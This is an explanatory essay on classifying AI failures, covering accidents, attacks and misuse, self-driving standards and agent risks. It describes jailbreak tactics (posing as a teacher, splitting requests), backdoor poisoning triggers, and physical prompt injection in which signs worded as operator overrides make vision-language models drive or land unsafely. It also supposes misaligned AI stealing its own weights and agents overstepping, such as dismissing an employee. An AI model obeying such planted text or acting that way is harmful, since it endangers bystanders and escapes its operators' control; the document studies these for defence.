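Language models tend to make similar errors, so asking several models for a second opinion gives less protection than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar average, 0.83, for pairs of small models estimating quantities. Measures less sensitive to extreme values gave about 0.65, which is still high. Switching to more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds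 that they tend to share more of their errors.

An engineer can measure how often fog occurs and add a sensor that works in it. The fog will not change in response, but an attacker can look for a new trick that fools all four sensors. Shared errors also help explain why attacks practised on a substitute model worked against Proofpoint's email filter.

### When is average-case testing enough?

Average-case testing runs a system on inputs like those it will receive in use and counts the mistakes. It is suitable when occasional failures are tolerable, the test conditions match real use, and either nobody benefits from a failure or no outsider can influence the inputs. An app that sorts a family's holiday photos probably meets these conditions.

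The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate being claimed. Passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure is fairly good evidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, since a system that failed that often would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Showing a rate below 1 in a billion this way would take about three billion tests. Engineers therefore multiply the failure rates of separate parts instead, so their estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

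Worst-case testing searches for the most damaging input within a stated range. It is necessary when someone can choose the inputs and gain from a failure, especially if they can keep trying. Spam filters and face recognition locks need it for this reason. A system for which even one failure would be unacceptable also needs it, even if nobody is likely to attack it.

The "worst case" covers only the range that the testers chose. In 2018, the strongest defence for a classifier of handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes to every pixel. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across the image at a random angle, which left the digit readable. They typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake.

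Many systems face a mixture of honest users and attackers. Suppose that a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by a and lowers the error rate under attack by b, and that attackers supply a share p of all inputs. If all errors are equally costly, the defence reduces total errors when pb > (1 − p)a, which means that

p > a / (a + b).

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that it is usually unrealistic to assume that attackers are never present or always present. A company rarely knows in advance how often attackers will be present, and the errors they cause may cost far more than ordinary ones. A bank, for example, would need to include those costs in the calculation.

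### One list or two?

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue for distinguishing accidents from attacks because they need different tools. Their example is a message that may change on its way to the recipient. A checksum, a short number calculated from the message, can reveal damage from random noise, but not changes made by an attacker who also calculates a new checksum to match. Detecting those changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

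The code with the secret key would also detect random damage, but in machine learning, defending against attackers does not always protect against accidents. Ford and colleagues tested an image classifier trained to resist small malicious changes. It handled noise and blur better than an ordinary classifier, but its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast was 55 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary one. A company that tested only against attackers could have released a model that failed more often in bad light.

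The evidence also differs, since a record of a million uneventful uses is very useful for judging the risk of accidents but almost useless for judging the risk from an attacker who has not yet appeared. Lin and colleagues also think separate categories would help funders and regulators direct money and rules to the right problem. They still want organisations to manage both risks together, because an attacker may target a safety mechanism such as an emergency shutdown. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) goes further by grouping accidental mistakes and deliberately exploited flaws into one broad class of AI failures.

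A single list could describe each weakness once and record separately what might trigger it:

| Weakness | Accidental trigger | Deliberate trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier relies on colour or background | Someone uploads an unusual photograph | Someone looks for photographs that the classifier gets wrong |
| A scoring program checks only the format | A model fills a gap with invented text | A dishonest supplier submits worthless work in the right format |
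| A filter checks the wording of a command and ignores its effect | An agent deletes files with a command that the filter does not recognise | An attacker hides a harmful action inside a permitted command |
| Several sensors have the same blind spot | Thick fog | A disguise that fools all of them |

Zhong and colleagues found the filter weakness from the third row in 52 of their 290 reports. For example, a filter might block the usual command for deleting files but not the many other commands that do the same thing. The reports included both ordinary mistakes by models and attacks, and 21 involved prompt injection. These numbers come from cases that people chose to publish, so they do not measure how common each trigger is.

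Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user approves them. It works the same way whether a model's mistake or a malicious web page prompted the changes, so it can deal with both accidents and attacks. In 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Holding back changes can't undo a password leak, so the system also controls which files an agent may open.

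A single list works better for choosing repairs, because with separate lists for accidents and attacks, two teams might fix the same filter twice or each leave it to the other. Setting priorities still takes two estimates for each weakness: how often the trigger for an accident occurs in normal use, and how much time, money and skill an attacker needs. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who copied a credit-scoring model with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. No ordinary customer would send those queries by chance, so the accident rate would be close to zero, but almost anyone with the right software could carry out the attack.

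## Where do misuse and harm without a single culprit fit?

Copying a bank's credit-scoring model is an attack on an AI system. Asking a chatbot to write false loan applications is misuse, because the person is using an AI system to attack the bank, and the chatbot may have worked exactly as its developer designed it.

The difference affects who can prevent the harm. The bank can limit how many queries a stranger sends to the bank's model, but it doesn't control the chatbot. The chatbot's developer could refuse such requests or close the user's account, but it loses no money if the bank makes a bad loan.

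*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is a database of AI risks maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It lists attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, and has a separate domain for malicious uses such as disinformation, fraud and weapons.

### One fake news story, two cells

Yampolskiy's pathway matrix does not separate attacks from misuse, since cell b (deliberate causes after deployment) covers both hackers and malicious users. Researchers who work with the matrix also disagree about whether misuse belongs in that cell. Slattery and colleagues use cell b for generating fake news with a language model for political gain. But Aliman and colleagues put AI-made disinformation under risk Ia (malicious design before deployment), along with the case of a fraudster who used a cloned voice to obtain about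 $243,000 from a British company.

Each answer depends on what counts as "the system" and when its deployment begins. For Slattery and colleagues, the system is the language model. A company had released it for general use before the user came to it with a political aim, so the danger arose after deployment. Aliman and colleagues' answer makes sense if the system is the tool the criminal prepares, and deployment begins when the criminal uses it on a victim. Cloning the voice is then part of development, and the phone call is deployment.

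Both readings are reasonable, and each suits some cases better. A propagandist who trains a model on a politician's speeches is a designer, while one who types a request into a public chatbot is only a user. Someone who connects a public chatbot to 500 fake accounts and gives it standing instructions falls somewhere in between.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, separate the builder's intent from the user's. They compare a system built to do harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a user can still turn into a weapon. An analyst who records both intentions does not have to decide when deployment began. The public chatbot has a well-meaning builder and a malicious user, so the builder may be able to stop the campaign. If the propagandist built the tool, there is no well-meaning builder to step in. However, they warn that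 a user's intent is often hard to discern and may change over time.

### Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Suppose a criminal poses as a computer security teacher to get a model to write malware it would otherwise refuse to write. The criminal has attacked the model's safeguards and, by using the malware, also misused the model. This counts as an attack even though the model did what its user wanted, because the developer who operates the model did not want it to behave that way.

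Attack and misuse can also occur separately:

| | The user wants to harm someone | The user does not want to harm anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **The user gets around a safeguard** | A criminal tricks a model into writing malware (attack and misuse) | A bored student tricks a model into writing an obscene poem (attack only) |
| **The user gets around no safeguard** | A fraudster asks for a polite payment reminder and sends it to strangers (misuse only) | Ordinary use |

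If a classification allows only one label, jailbreaking has to go under either attacks or misuse. François and colleagues list simple jailbreaking as a risk to the model's integrity, alongside other attacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers it under misuse. NIST's taxonomy comes closest to recording both, because it treats misuse as the goal of an attack.

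Both are worth recording because they need different defences. Stronger safeguards might have stopped the student and the criminal, but nothing in the text of a payment reminder would reveal the fraud. The developer would have to notice something else, such as one account requesting reminders in the names of forty companies.

A user can also make an obvious attack look like ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that harmful answers have become harder to get out of models, but that users sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The safeguards may be meant to allow each step, so a developer who checks requests one at a time could miss the plan.

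Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a harder case. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove these models' safeguards more easily and that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it. Someone who removes the safeguards from a private copy is also that copy's operator, so it is doubtful whether this is an attack, though using the copy to hurt people would still be misuse.

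### Three ways to draw the line

Lin and colleagues divide the field by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A chatbot that gives a trusting user bad medical advice has a safety problem, while jailbreaking and deliberate misuse are security problems. The best reason for this division is that adversaries, unlike accidents, adapt to defences.

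The fraudster's payment reminder fits this scheme poorly. Lin and colleagues describe a security problem as an adversary exploiting a vulnerability to get at something of value, such as the model or its training data. The fraudster is an adversary but exploits no weakness in the model, and the target is a stranger's savings. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse "often lies at the intersection" of safety and security.

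Bengio and colleagues use "safety" more broadly. They call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and secure if it resists technical interference such as cyberattacks. They divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

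Lin and colleagues cite the 2025 edition of the same report as an example of how loosely people use the word "safety". But the report's broad definition covers a danger that a government could miss if it asked only whether a model was reliable and hard to hack. A model that gives a novice accurate instructions for making a biological weapon has not malfunctioned, and nobody needs to have tampered with it. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way.

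Shah and colleagues at DeepMind group risks by the kind of remedy they need:

| Risk area | What happens | Main driver | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Monitoring, restricted access, training the model to refuse, protecting it from theft |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Better oversight during training, and controls that treat the AI as an untrusted insider |
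| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | New norms and institutions |

If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, it has made a mistake. If the agent knew and overloaded the line anyway, against its developer's wishes, it would be misaligned. An investigator therefore has to find out what the agent knew, which may be difficult. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, even for a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.

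Grouping risks by remedy is especially helpful for misuse and misalignment, because reducing one can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is also more useful to a terrorist. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and recommend good governance and technical controls to limit misuse. A developer who tracked only a combined "safety" score might not notice that one risk fell while the other rose.

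DeepMind's definition of misuse, however, requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it leaves out people who build a disinformation generator and use it as they planned. Yampolskiy thought this kind of malicious design was the most important problem. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own parameters, in which case they would combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment.

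### A contractor's question

In a 2025 US Department of Justice case, a contractor allegedly wiped government databases and asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. The case shows how the three schemes apply to a real allegation.

| Scheme | Classification | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Security, because the contractor acted deliberately | The allegation describes an attack on databases but no attack on the AI tool |
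| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, under cyberattacks, and therefore a safety issue | The label does not show how much the tool contributed |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, assuming that the developer did not want the tool to help hide a crime | They limit their work to harm on a scale that would significantly hurt humanity |

All three schemes can recognise the malicious intent, but the AI tool probably contributed little to the damage. The contractor could delete databases without it, and instructions for clearing logs are easy to find elsewhere. The tool therefore seems to have posed little of what Bengio and colleagues call "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible.

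The tool's developer would also have had trouble preventing this. System administrators have legitimate reasons to ask how to clear logs, so refusing everyone who asks would mostly inconvenience honest people. Removing the contractor's access to the databases in time would have prevented much more harm than any change to the tool. An incident record that said only "AI misuse" would direct attention to the tool instead of the failure to remove that access.

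### When nothing breaks and nobody means harm

All three schemes include misuse in some form, but only those of Bengio and Shah have a category for harm that comes from the wider situation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts overlook such harm if they sort everything into accidents and misuse. Those two labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as a person misusing a system or a system misbehaving, when the incentives that led to that step may matter more. Dafoe later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which includes structural risks.

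Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If one country uses AI to track another's submarines and missile launchers more accurately, the other may fear losing its weapons before it can use them. In a crisis, it then has a reason to strike first, even if it only wants to defend itself. The AI has worked as designed, neither government wanted a war, and the fighting might not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is.

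They identify structural causes by asking whether a change in one person's or organisation's behaviour would have made much difference. Competition between companies can produce the same pattern. Suppose that two companies sell household robots to a million customers between them. An untested robot injures 20 customers per million each year, and a thoroughly tested one injures 10. (These figures are invented.)

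| What the companies do | Injuries per year |
|---|---|
| Neither tests thoroughly | 20 |
| One tests, launches late and keeps only 100,000 customers | 18 + 1 = 19 |
| Both test thoroughly | 10 |

If only one company tests, it prevents a single injury and loses most of its business. A rule that makes both companies test prevents ten injuries, and neither company loses customers to a faster rival. An investigator who looked at each injury separately would find an accident every time and might recommend retraining an engineer.

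Zwetsloot and Dafoe also apply their argument to Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. Engineers had reportedly switched off emergency braking because they feared an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

An analyst can keep the division between accidents and misuse and record structural causes in a separate field. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, including intent and the shape of the causal path. An analyst could then record the Uber crash as both unintentional and partly structural. When the NTSB later reported a technical reason for switching off Volvo's brakes (the clash of radar frequencies), the analyst could have given less weight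 to competitive pressure without reclassifying the crash.

A separate field also avoids excusing the people involved. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, said in an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He pointed out that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. If "structural" were a rival category, a company could try to escape blame by pointing to its competitors.

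The field needs a fairly strict definition of structural risk, because some incentive lies behind almost every failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category for risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Chin places structural risks among those with non-linear causes, such as feedback loops and cascading failures. That description fits a collapsing supply chain, but not a case in which an engineer's worry leads directly to a disabled brake. It would be more useful to name the specific pressure and ask whether one company could have resisted it alone.

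Even a well-defined field is useful only if someone creates a record. Aliman and colleagues describe a failed coup in Gabon that stemmed partly from a false belief that an official video of the president was a deepfake. The belief was plausible because deepfake technology existed, and they note that such confusion can recur without anyone deliberately causing it. If an incident database's form starts with the AI system that failed, someone reporting this case would have nothing to enter.

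## What does an open environment add to the classification?

The main hazard in cell f of Yampolskiy's matrix (environment, after deployment) is a bit that flips in memory. This hazard is fairly simple because engineers know everything that can happen to a bit, nobody decides when one flips, and the next flip does not depend on how the system responded to the last.

A driverless car works in an **open environment**, a setting whose conditions, people and content the designers can neither list in advance nor control. No test plan can include every combination of low sun, dirt, roadworks and unusual signs. Strangers can also change what the car's sensors detect without access to its software, for example by painting on a road sign.

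Each action also changes the next input. A car that misses a stop sign is soon in a junction, where braking may be more dangerous than driving on. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked AI driving models in closed-loop tests, in which a model's decisions affect what it sees next. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions, depending on what they targeted. Sometimes an attack hid one failure by causing another, because the car was already on an unstable course. The size of a model's initial error therefore did not reliably predict the harm that followed.

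Safety and security researchers have both recognised the importance of this loop. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, leaves out malicious use but notes that a system that runs for a long time without a reset has more time to drift from its specification and meet new conditions. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, by Radanliev, Santos and Maple, starts from attacks and reaches a similar view. It treats resistance to attack as a property of an agent interacting with its environment over time rather than a fixed property of a model.

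The loop makes incidents harder to classify. A car's failure can create an external fault for the same car by giving it a new and more difficult input, so an investigator has to decide how far back to look for the cause.

### Five ways to miss a stop sign

Suppose that a driverless car misreads a stop sign and drives through a junction without stopping. Any of these causes could be responsible:

| Cause | Did anyone want the car to fail? | When the cause arose | Pathway matrix | More specific class |
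|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare from a low sun | No | In use | f (environment) | Common corruption |
| Graffiti on the sign | No | In use | f (environment) | Common corruption |
| A sticker designed to fool the car | Yes | In use | b (on purpose) | Evasion |
| A written notice that the car's language model takes as an order | Yes | In use | b (on purpose) | Indirect prompt injection |
| Tampered training data | Yes | In training | a (on purpose) | Poisoning |

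The three failures would look the same to a witness and could cause the same injuries, but they need different repairs. A better camera might deal with the glare, and more training pictures of defaced signs might deal with the graffiti. Neither would remove a flaw that a saboteur had planted in the training data.

Graffiti is deliberate, but the vandal is probably not thinking about cars. If it makes a driverless car fail, the failure counts as an accident here because nobody intended it. If a teenager sprayed the same pattern after reading that it confuses driverless cars, that would be an attack. The paint would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need evidence of what the vandal knew.

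Even a close look at the sign may not show which kind of attack occurred. With backdoor poisoning, a saboteur could make the car read any stop sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit sign. At the junction, this would look like an ordinary sticker attack. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to examine the training data or test whether the square has the same effect on models trained on clean data.

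Glare and graffiti, like snow on a sign, could also count as design mistakes (cell c) if the developer should have expected them.

### Three standards for one car

Carmakers divide these causes among three standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. That includes a broken camera and the flipped bit, but none of the five causes in the table, because all five can occur while the car's electronics are working properly.

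*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 was not enough for AI because its methods are designed to find hardware and software failures, not the limits of a component that works as built but sometimes fails to recognise what is in front of it.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers those limits. It deals with two kinds of weakness. An **insufficiency of specification** is something the designers left out, such as an uncommon road sign. A **performance insufficiency** is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either can cause harm when a **triggering condition** activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is the system's inaccurate perception,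 and the trigger is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

Glare and graffiti belong under ISO 21448. The standard also requires carmakers to look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet, which is reasonable because no one can list every condition a car might encounter. ISO concedes that one could interpret the insufficiencies the standard covers as a kind of fault, but keeps them separate because they need different measures.

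The standard also includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO defines misuse as using a vehicle in a way its manufacturer did not intend, without intending harm. For example, a driver who falls asleep while supervising a driving assistant is misusing it. This is almost the opposite of misuse in the sense of deliberately using AI to harm others.

The Uber crash illustrates these terms, although the standard came later and applies to production vehicles, not prototypes. The software made no allowance for jaywalkers, which is an insufficiency of specification. The operator's failure to watch the road resembles what ISO calls indirect misuse, which makes the harm harder to prevent but does not trigger the system's dangerous behaviour.

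ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO/SAE, 2021), a joint standard from ISO and the engineers' association SAE International, covers attacks. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning. Tampered training data fits best under this standard, at least if the saboteur broke into the developer's computers, and less well if the saboteur only posted doctored pictures online for the developer to collect.

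| Standard | What it covers | Causes of the missed stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | None of the five |
| ISO 21448 | Designs that work as built but are inadequate for some conditions or foreseeable misuse | Glare, graffiti |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Tampered training data |
| No clear home | | The sticker, the written notice |

Neither of the last two standards clearly covers the sticker or the notice. ISO's overview of the standards assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to ISO 21448, and attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. A sticker attack exploits an insufficiency of an AI algorithm, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers a vehicle's components and interfaces, and a carmaker could reasonably count the camera as an interface. But a security team might just as reasonably treat the problem as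 poor perception, because someone who puts a sticker on a street sign has not touched the vehicle or its software.

The gap matters most if each team assumes the other is dealing with the problem. Making the sign reader better at handling graffiti, as ISO 21448 encourages, would probably defeat some stickers too. But an attacker could still search for patterns that work, because making random errors rarer only slightly increases the smallest change to a sign that causes an error. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, and a new edition could state which team has to search for those patterns.

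### People who stand in the way

Bystanders can stop a driverless car without hacking it, by standing in front of it or putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. When a protester does this, it counts as an attack on the car's availability, because the protester means to stop the car against its operator's wishes.

This attack is odd, however, because the car correctly detects the person in front of it and stops, as it should. A software update that made it less likely to stop for people would be far worse than the delay. The remedy probably lies outside the car, perhaps in a remote operator who can talk to the protester, or in the law.

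The standards do not classify this case clearly either. ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse by "other road participants", which might cover a child who jumps in front of cars for fun. But it excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. A draft reproduced by the catalogue company GlobalSpec gives the example of a driver who uses a fake hand to fool a system that checks for hands on the wheel. A protester with a traffic cone resembles both the child and the driver. ISO/SAE 21434 also fits poorly, because nobody has interfered with the electronics.

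Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a general reason for such difficulties. Many failures of complex systems come from unexpected interactions between parts that are all working correctly, often because engineers defined the system too narrowly. A blocked ambulance behind the car is not a failure if the system is only the car, but it is a failure that the designers should have considered if the system includes the street and the people on it.

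### Leaving the approved conditions

Engineers can't list every condition on the road, but they can specify an **operational design domain**, the set of conditions under which a driving system is meant to work. For example, a company might approve a car for motorways in daylight and dry weather. The conditions can also concern the car itself, such as its speed or how well its sensors are working.

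Leaving the domain deserves its own category because it can happen without a malfunction, an attack or a design mistake. If fog rolls in during a trip, the car may still be working as specified, but nobody has shown that it is safe in fog. Whether this leads to harm depends on whether the car notices and how the car or driver responds. Under ISO's levels of automation, the driver has to respond at the lower levels, while a level 4 car has to respond by itself, for example by stopping somewhere safe. A level 5 car can't leave its domain because the domain has no limits.

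A domain exit occurs when a system operates outside the conditions its developer specified for its use, whereas distributional shift, in the Microsoft and Harvard list, occurs when conditions differ from those of the tests. A car may drive well outside its domain, or fail inside it because the tests missed something. Because the developer sets the domain, it helps to determine who is responsible for a failure. If glare causes a crash in a car approved for low sun, the developer has to explain why the approval was wrong, but if the car was approved only for cloudy days, investigators would ask why it was still driving.

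A sixth way for a car to miss a stop sign is for the driver to take it out of its domain. In one of ISO's examples, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the car does not react to a stop sign. ISO counts this as misuse by the driver, whether or not the car had a way to prevent it. An incident record should still include whether the car had one, because a location check could stop the next driver from doing the same.

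Operational design domains are less useful against attackers. A car can often detect rain or darkness and hand over control, but it cannot detect that someone has planted a deceptive sign, so a rule restricting it to roads without such signs would be useless.

### From a fooled model to a crashed car

An attack that makes a model misread an image does not necessarily make a car crash. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified attacks that researchers had shown to affect the whole vehicle in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. They searched three databases for papers from January 2017 to January 2024 and found 9,748. They filtered these by journal and conference, then by title and abstract, which left 30. Following citations brought the number up to 50, and they kept 21 after reading those in full.

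The taxonomy has 12 dimensions. Applied to two of the causes of the missed stop sign, it might give this result:

| Dimension | Sticker | Tampered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Application domain | Car | Car |
| Model under attack | Sign detector | Sign detector |
| System under attack | The car's driving software | The car's driving software |
| Attack scenario | The car approaches the altered sign | The car approaches a sign with a yellow square |
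| Attacked target | The sign | The training data |
| Attacker's capability | Changing the environment | Manipulating the model |
| Attack type | Evasion | Poisoning |
| Attacker's knowledge | Possibly only the model's inputs and outputs | The training data |
| Attack and error specificity | Stop signs only, any wrong reading | Stop signs only, one chosen wrong reading |
| Failure specificity | The car must not stop | The car must not stop |
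| Model-level result | Misses the sign | Takes it for a speed limit sign |
| System-level result | The car ignores the sign | The car ignores the sign |

Separating the last two rows is the main improvement over schemes that cover only the model. It lets an analyst record that an attack fooled the sign detector without affecting the car, perhaps because a map also showed the stop sign. The taxonomy does not cover glare or graffiti because neither involves an attacker.

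All 21 papers report a failure of the vehicle because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers that did not, so this is not a success rate. Eighteen papers are about cars and three are about drones, and most of the tests took place in simulators. In one test, the attackers had poisoned a driving model so that a mark on a billboard made the car turn right and leave the road. Most attacks required full knowledge of the model, which makes them less realistic, but almost none required inside knowledge of the rest of the car.

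The boundary of the taxonomy is a little unclear. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level attack as one that manipulates the vehicle's environment, but several papers in their taxonomy use malware or other means to change the model's input directly. These attacks belong in a taxonomy of attacks on vehicles, though a system that read road signs better would not stop them.

### Stickers on real cars

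Sticker attacks have worked much less well on cars that people can buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute model, 28 never worked and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

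One likely reason for the failures is that the cars keep each detected sign and its location in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the car at every moment when it might detect the sign, whereas fooling it once is enough to make it detect a sign that isn't there.

If an attack has probability p of working at each of n independent moments, the chance of hiding a sign at all of them is pⁿ, while the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one half and n at 5, these chances are about 3 per cent and 97 per cent. Successive camera images are similar, so the moments are not really independent and the true gap may be smaller.

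These results don't show that commercial cars are safe from stickers. Wang and colleagues used attacks developed on publicly available models, so an attacker who bought one of the cars and practised on it might do better. The memory that protects a car from a hidden stop sign could also make it remember a false one. Classifying both hiding a sign and faking one as "evasion" would obscure this difference, which matters when choosing a defence.

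### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots and experimental cars use vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input and can explain their decisions in words. These models may cope better with unfamiliar situations because they can reason about what they see. But they can also read, so an attacker can give a robot instructions by writing them where its camera will see them.

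Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for wordings, colours and positions that would make a model follow a sign. They assumed that the attacker could query the model but knew nothing about its internal workings. They then printed the best signs and tested them on a small robot vehicle with another vehicle in its way, so that the correct decision was to stop. The table shows how often the model told the robot to go ahead:

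| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle in front | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o identified driving on as a collision risk but went ahead because a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" suggested it was safe.

InternVL made the same mistake 17.4 per cent of the time when there was no sign. With a hostile sign on the vehicle in front, the rate was 54.3 per cent, so up to about a third of those wrong decisions might have happened anyway. Finding a malicious sign at the scene is therefore good evidence of an attempted attack, but does not prove that the sign caused the crash.

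In a simulation by Burbano and colleagues, a drone always landed on a clear roof instead of one covered in debris. After they attached a sign saying that it was safe to land, the drone chose the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports attack success rates above 80 per cent in physical tests with several models, and between 55 and 97 per cent at night. These results do not show that such signs would work on commercial cars, which may not let a language model make the final decision.

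A sign's wording can make a large difference. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested signs on three models that plan the movements of a robot arm. Signs that looked like ordinary labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. One worded as an operator's override, telling the robot to use only the green basket, worked 80 per cent of the time on average. Stating the operator's own rule more explicitly sometimes made the signs work more often, because it gave them a rule to overwrite.

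Better models will not necessarily solve the problem. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models of the kind used in wearable devices and found that larger ones were generally easier to mislead. Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o followed more signs than InternVL partly because it was better at reading them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) fed the text straight into the robot's software, and describes its success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some signs. Those errors will offer less protection as cameras and models get better at reading.

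A written sign can mislead a car even when there is no attacker. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gives the example of a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT", which a model followed although its user had told it to drive ahead. This is an accident under ISO 21448 if the billboard only advertises a nearby shop, but an indirect prompt injection if someone put it there to divert cars.

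Ignoring all written text would prevent both, but the car would also ignore a sign saying that the road is closed. In the same tests, an unprotected model did ignore such a sign and drove on. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a home, where a device can learn to recognise a few people. Burbano and colleagues point out that it fails on a public street, where the car may have to obey a sign held up by a road worker it has never encountered.

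They conclude that a robot must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. A second system could check that judgement, but it would also need information about what is happening on the road, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that such guards are hard to build without using AI for perception. A map of stop signs would help in the original example, because nobody at the roadside can alter it, but it would not show a temporary sign that a road crew put up that morning.

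## How do taxonomies for AI agents combine safety and security failures?

An agent adds tools, memory, permissions and often other agents to a language model, and each addition makes new accidents and new attacks possible. For example, a driverless car that obeys a sign planted by an attacker may make one dangerous turn, but an office assistant built on a similar model can obey a planted email, save the instruction in memory and follow it again the next week.

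| Addition | By accident | By attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | An agent told to keep a server running switches off security updates, because they require restarts | Someone alters a tool so that it sends documents to the wrong address |
| Memory | An agent keeps following a temporary instruction after it has lapsed | Someone plants an instruction that the agent follows in later sessions |
| Permissions | A manager asks for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent dismisses the employee | A junior user gets a powerful agent to do something the user may not do |
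| Other agents | One agent invents a fact and the others rely on it | Someone adds a malicious agent with the same name as a trusted one |

Most of these examples come from *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), by Bryan, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with US and other allied agencies. Security engineers call the attack in the permissions row a "confused deputy".

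### Microsoft's four boxes

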